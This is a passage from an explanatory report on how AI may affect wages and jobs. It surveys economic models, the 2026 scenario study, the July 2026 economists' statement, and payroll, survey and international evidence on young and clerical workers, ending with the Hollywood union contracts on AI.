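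Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder result about full automation. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, separates work that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy, from work that it can, such as live performance. Computers eventually do all of the essential work. A worker is then worth the computing power that it would take to replace them, and this is more than nothing because computing power is scarce. If $H$ is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work and $Q$ is what the economy's computers have, the labour share cannot exceed

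$$\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

If computing power is nine times the amount needed to replicate all human work, the labour share is at most 10 percent, and it approaches zero as computing power grows. Total wages nevertheless stay at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo proves this by noting that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much.

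The proof holds only if people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of AI for them. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, an AI research institute, made a related argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). If AI workers multiply faster than the other inputs to production, each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less output, and pay can fall below what a person needs to live. Barnett accepts that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but this guarantees only that they could find work, not that it would pay enough to live on. Restrepo acknowledges the exception but replies that AI would probably expand the supply of energy and usable land as well.

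Other inputs also help explain why Korinek and Suh are gloomier. In their model, workers start out with machines that make them more productive. With technology otherwise unchanged, full automation reduces their wages to what they could produce with no machines at all. Restrepo's guarantee covers workers as a group, so a person's pay can still fall suddenly when the last protected task that uses their skill is automated.

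Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, worries more about what developers choose to build. In a 2022 essay, he argued that AI that imitates people makes them easy to replace and weakens their bargaining position, a danger he called the "Turing Trap". He contrasted this with AI that does what people cannot do, which gives them something new to work with. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson borrow his example of the ancient Greeks, who would still have had no flight, telecommunications or penicillin if they had automated all of their work.

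This distinction is hard to apply to an actual product, though. The customer service assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied helped beginners because it had learned to imitate the best agents. Whether such a tool replaces workers or trains them may depend more on the employer than on the developer.

### Arguments for continuity

David Autor, with the computer scientist and economist Neil Thompson, argues that which tasks a machine takes over matters more than how many. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work, and computers have since taken over much of it. Accounting clerks lost simple work such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do what was left, so wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing that had required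 training, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could now do the job, and employment grew by 175 percent while wages fell by 13 percent.

Online shopping presumably also increased the demand for inventory clerks, so the pair is better as an illustration than as proof. For broader evidence, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise required in 303 US occupations by the specialised vocabulary in the task descriptions. Between 1980 and 2018, when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent.

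On this view, AI will affect workers as computers did, but in different occupations. A senior programmer who hands routine debugging to AI can spend more time on design and may earn more. A junior programmer loses the basic coding that made up most of the job's value. If AI makes diagnosis easy, doctors may earn less and nurse practitioners more. Exposure to AI therefore does not indicate whether a worker's pay will rise or fall.

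The mechanism works only while some part of the job is left for workers, and Autor and Thompson do not assume that some part always will be. In chess, a human and a computer playing together could beat either one alone for only a few years, after which the human no longer helped. They also think AI differs "profoundly" from earlier technology because it learns from examples and so gets around Polanyi's paradox. They reject the idea that there is only so much new expertise to acquire, and point out that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new expertise may come too slowly, and it usually benefits people other than those who lost out, as when displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040.

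Acemoglu's best-known argument for continuity is a calculation from 2024, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It rests on a standard result: a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. The steps were these:

1. About 19.9 percent of work, weighted by pay, was exposed to AI.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all work.
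3. In two early experiments, AI saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs. Labour made up about 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total saving on them was about 15.4 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu considered even this estimate too high, because the early experiments covered tasks with a clear measure of success and later uses would include harder tasks. MIT Sloan gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough.

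Acemoglu's inputs date from the first years of language models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses newer ones. Workers with AI were 81 percent more productive in its experiments, and the average gain over the decade rises to 175 percent with expected improvements in AI. Multiplying that by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent) and the labour share (57 percent) gives about 20 percent, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Much of the difference comes from the method rather than from better AI. The newer calculation skips Acemoglu's second step and assumes that firms would use AI for every exposed task. It also multiplies by the rise in productivity instead of the time saved, which is only 64 percent for a worker who gets 2.75 times as much done. Using that time saving, and Acemoglu's estimate that firms will find AI worthwhile for 23 percent of exposed tasks, the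 result is about 1.7 percent. The dispute is then about how many tasks firms will find it worthwhile to hand over, and the 2024 estimate of that share is the input most likely to be out of date.

MAI-DxO outscored physicians on the most difficult journal cases, though only in simulation, so diagnosis also looks like a less safe example of a hard task. Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent and thought about 5 percent of tasks would be profitably automated, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said very large gains would need something close to AGI.

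His low estimate is easy to mistake for reassurance about jobs. In his own model with Restrepo, automation that saves little money is the worst kind for workers. Acemoglu wants AI that lets people do things they could not do before. Asked where such new tasks will come from, he answered, "I don't think we know those yet," in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects bottlenecks to slow AI down. In a 2025 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that the more productive AI becomes, the more the remaining human obstacles matter. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, how quickly new medicines arrive will depend on how fast regulators can approve them. In the five-task example, the remaining hour of human work limits how much anyone can produce, and its value rises.

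Bottlenecks protect workers only if the scarce resource is human labor. A slow approval process is also a bottleneck, but it employs few people. Bottlenecks may also be temporary. Restrepo's central result is that a growing economy eventually automates every bottleneck, because removing one becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy expands. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economists as divided over how much bottlenecks will limit growth, with Charles Jones expecting "weak links" to hold it back and other recent work finding that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

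Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the changes organisations must make to use them. Those organisational changes are limited by how fast people can adapt, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electricity until owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as many factory jobs came to consist of tending machines.

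Electricity needed new wiring and new buildings, whereas offices can use AI on computers they already have, and AI can do some of the work of integrating itself. If machines can eventually do the supervising too, slow adoption would only postpone the displacement of workers. The delay would still help workers a great deal, because an occupation can shrink largely through retirement and young people's career choices over forty years, but not over five.

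### Three scenarios for 2030

By late 2026, some people in this dispute were using a common framework. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a task-based model of the US economy and ran it with three sets of assumptions about AI. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the study through its Anthropic Institute. Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

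| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP in 2030, compared with no AI** | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| **Labour share in 2030 (now about 60%)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Thinking work in 2030** | Little change; overall unemployment a tenth of a point higher | Wages about flat, employment down about 4% | Wages 11.5% lower than without AI; nearly one in five workers unemployed |

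The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the extreme one resembles Korinek and Suh's path to AGI. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so little change in employment in 2026 would be compatible with all three.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers' total income hardly changes because labour's smaller share of income offsets the growth. Workers adjust by leaving thinking work. Programmers and call centre agents look for jobs as electricians or nurses, and pay outside thinking work is 34 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This nearly reverses the twentieth-century pattern, and the result depends on leaving out advances in robotics. The model also assumes that people who switch immediately earn the full pay of their new occupation, with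 no loss for the skills they leave behind, which makes the move look easier than it is.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* defines its scenarios partly by how many new tasks for people come with each task that AI takes over. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people, so it is not evidence that new tasks will fail to appear. Some reviewers thought this scenario was better described as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others found that the modest scenario understates what is already visible.

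### The July 2026 statement

Two months before the scenarios appeared, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised a short public statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced more than 200 signers on July 13, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Acemoglu, Cowen and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, Fortune (2026) reported.

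The statement is conditional throughout. According to it, AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, which "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It "could" also bring risks, including large-scale job displacement. An economist who puts the chance of such displacement at 5 percent can sign as honestly as one who puts it at 90 percent, so the signatures show that economists take the possibility seriously, not that they expect it.

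The statement is firmer about what to do, calling for institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu signed because he wants AI to be steered. He called the pursuit of AGI an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work "in all but name". The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* reported that he still doubts AI will advance as fast as its promoters say, but thinks the harm to people's livelihoods would be severe if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster.

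## What has happened to jobs in thinking work since 2022

Most studies of AI and employment start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI differs from earlier automation, employment since then should have fallen in non-routine thinking work, such as programming and law, and people who can't get those jobs should be struggling to find comparable ones. If AI is affecting jobs the way computers did, routine office jobs should have shrunk while non-routine ones held steady or grew.

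Total employment figures do not yet show which of these views is right. Acemoglu expects small effects for a decade, and even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues hardly differs from the modest one before 2027. It is more useful to know which thinking jobs are shrinking, who would have held them, and whether their employers are using AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time staff at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

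They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

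$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

The same measure stood at 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent. Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

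Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Where handing tasks to AI was one standard deviation more common, employment was about 10 percent lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 percent lower at 26 to 30, with little difference among older workers. Where working through tasks with AI was more common, employment was not lower among the young and was about 2 percent higher at ages 41 to 49. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners and helping experts, although how people use one company's software is only a rough guide to what their employers do.

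Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest an explanation close to Polanyi's paradox. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. If this is right, AI has so far mostly replaced professional knowledge that people can put into words. But the measure of codified knowledge depends heavily on how much schooling a job requires, and its link with young people's employment is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. The link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remains after the same control.

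Base salaries have followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the data leave out bonuses and share awards, which matter most in well-paid professions. Wages may also be slow to adjust.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

In the payroll study, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, before any controls. When the study controls for the share of graduates, the relative fall halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. In a second sample, the same control leaves a fall of 6 points, which could be due to chance. The study does not estimate how much of the fall AI caused.

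Whether to control for education depends on why young graduates are having trouble. If the pandemic disrupted their education and left them less prepared, the smaller figure, with the control, is better. If AI is good at what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI boomed relative to the least exposed. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019, and nearly all of that further drop came after November 2022, so the end of the boom cannot explain the whole decline.

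Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a critical review of these studies, describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto-Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and while rates were rising. In the payroll data, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the results almost not at all, and the gap kept widening after rates came down. But that measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected employers of office workers.

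The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

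The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, blames weak hiring in general. In *Class of 2026*, it points out that hiring is low across industries, including those that employ few young graduates, and that the information sector, thought to be more exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. When firms hire little and few staff leave, people looking for a first job suffer most. This may well explain much of graduates' difficulty, but it explains less of the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that do not require a degree.

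### Graduates, and firms that use AI

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for signs that AI was shutting graduates out of work altogether. Such an effect should have appeared in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market after AI had spread widely through workplaces. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with graduates in the same months of the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

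Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted them. Including them added nearly two points to the rate, but the broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

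Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll study can both be right. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a restaurant job counts as employed in the survey but is missing from exposed work in the payroll data. Their finding makes mass unemployment among graduates unlikely so far, but leaves open whether graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has used the same monthly survey to study workers of all ages. It found little relationship between an occupation's exposure and changes in its employment, and a 2026 follow-up that adjusted for other differences between occupations found none, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). This agrees with the payroll study's result for all workers. A change confined to 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up 7 percent of the ADP sample, would barely move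 the totals.

None of these studies has data on which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) obtained such data for Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the tools arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

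Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, which is evidence against AI as the cause. AI could still have contributed, since a firm might stop hiring junior staff because it expects to use AI later, or because it is losing business to a rival that already does. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long stretches of office work.

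Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools when their employer did not promote them, and about 17 percent when it did. These tasks included checking AI's output and fitting the tools into existing procedures. Workers who changed occupations after adopting chatbots tended to move to better-paid ones, but too few did so to raise average earnings. New tasks like these can offset displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but nobody has shown that they add enough work to matter.

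Studies in other countries disagree about what happens inside firms. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. They identified these firms from job advertisements, which may not show who uses the tools. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in France, hiring of young people on permanent contracts fell more in exposed occupations, but firms using AI intensively did not differ from others in total employment.

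Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, examined 154 million employment records from 41 countries. To better isolate the effect of AI, they compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopted it with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of senior employees rose rather than because the number of juniors fell. A firm's junior share can therefore fall while its total employment grows, and the evidence that young people are being displaced is weaker than the share alone would suggest.

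### Which thinking jobs are shrinking

The Economist, in *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* (2026), compared more than 100 large white-collar occupations in the United States, grouped by their tasks into technical specialists, managers and coordinators, care workers, and back-office staff. Only routine back-office work had shrunk since late 2022. The number of insurance-claims clerks fell by 13 percent and that of secretaries and administrative assistants by 20 percent. The number of project managers and information-security experts rose by about 30 percent, that of software developers by 7 percent, and that of paralegals, whose work Frey and Osborne had rated as highly automatable, by 21 percent.

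Official figures are similar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks 18 occupations that it considers exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives and certain kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most.

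Most of these jobs were already declining because of computers. Clerical and administrative work fell from 18 percent of US employment in the 1980s to 10 percent, mostly before language models existed, so AI may have had little to do with its latest decline. By occupation, changes in employment since 2022 seem to continue the older pattern.

The payroll study partly supports this. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell about as much in the more exposed jobs as in the less exposed. Exposure made a clearer difference in occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, a group that probably includes many clerks and receptionists. The comparison among graduate jobs covers only a narrow range of exposure, because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates. Still, if AI were mainly reducing professionals' employment,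 we would expect exposure to make a clear difference among graduate jobs.

Software development is the main exception. The Economist counted more developers of all ages, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports substantial declines among the youngest developers at the firms in its payroll sample. Comparisons of whole occupations miss such declines, because an occupation can grow while its entry-level jobs disappear. Fairlie and Wu describe new graduates' work as relatively standardised, but it was not routine in the economists' sense, because nobody could have written down full rules for fixing a bug or drafting a simple program. The evidence that non-routine thinking work is being lost is therefore mostly about beginners, and it is weaker than the evidence on clerical jobs.

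The age pattern is less like that of past automation. Liu and colleagues found that older workers lost the most from earlier technology, but with AI, young workers appear to be losing out, while experience seems to protect older ones.

The comparison is uneven, though, because Liu and colleagues measured changes over ten years or more, long enough for employers to dismiss people and close departments, whereas the payroll data cover less than four years of generative AI. Firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so young people may only be the first to be affected. If AI learns what experienced workers know, or if employers decide they need fewer of them, the earlier pattern could return.

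### Forecasts and official assessments

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He has changed his emphasis several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he argued that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10 percent and get far more done. A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

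US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labour market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers, and pointed out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task.

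McCrory was describing the present and the year ahead, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Unemployment by occupation is also a weak measure of how beginners are faring, because people who have never had a job have no previous occupation to be counted under. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but it found some signs that employers in exposed occupations were hiring fewer young people. Amodei's prediction could still come true by 2030, but the 11 percent fall in the payroll study is far smaller than the half he predicted.

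Other AI leaders have expected faster change. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now, Fairlie and Wu report. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The United States now has a shortage of radiologists and more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read scans, but radiologists also check scans against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An ageing population also needs more scans.

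Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in May 2026 that the data showed "no sign" of people losing jobs to AI (Lee, 2026, *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*). The data don't support so strong a claim, because national figures can rule out a large wave of job losses but rarely show why a particular person lost a job. The Department of Labor plans a research hub that would combine government and company data. An official said in April that it would open in "the coming months" (FedScoop, 2026).

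YouGov polled 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026 for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost jobs. But workers can only guess why an employer let them go, and a question about lost jobs does not count graduates who were never hired. If employers are mainly cutting back on hiring, as the payroll study suggests, a poll like this will miss most of the effect.

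### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed in July. Pay and streaming were major issues in both strikes, but AI became one of the hardest to settle.

The writers feared that studios would use AI to draft scripts and then pay writers the lower fee for a rewrite. Their contract prevents this by not counting AI text as a writer's work or as source material, so a writer who receives an AI draft still gets the pay and credit due for an original script. Studios must disclose any AI material they give writers and cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts.

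Actors bargained over their likenesses. Studios now need an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica, and must pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. Studios may still use wholly synthetic performers, but must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

Video game performers began a strike over similar questions in July 2024. Their 2025 contract went further by letting them suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company cannot use their replicas to produce new material.

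Both unions won some control over how studios use AI and a share of the savings, but neither stopped studios from using it. They could win these terms because nearly all established writers and actors were members. Few programmers or customer service agents in the United States have a union that could bargain this way. Even in Hollywood, the contracts set what a studio must pay for a script or a performance, but not how many it has to buy.
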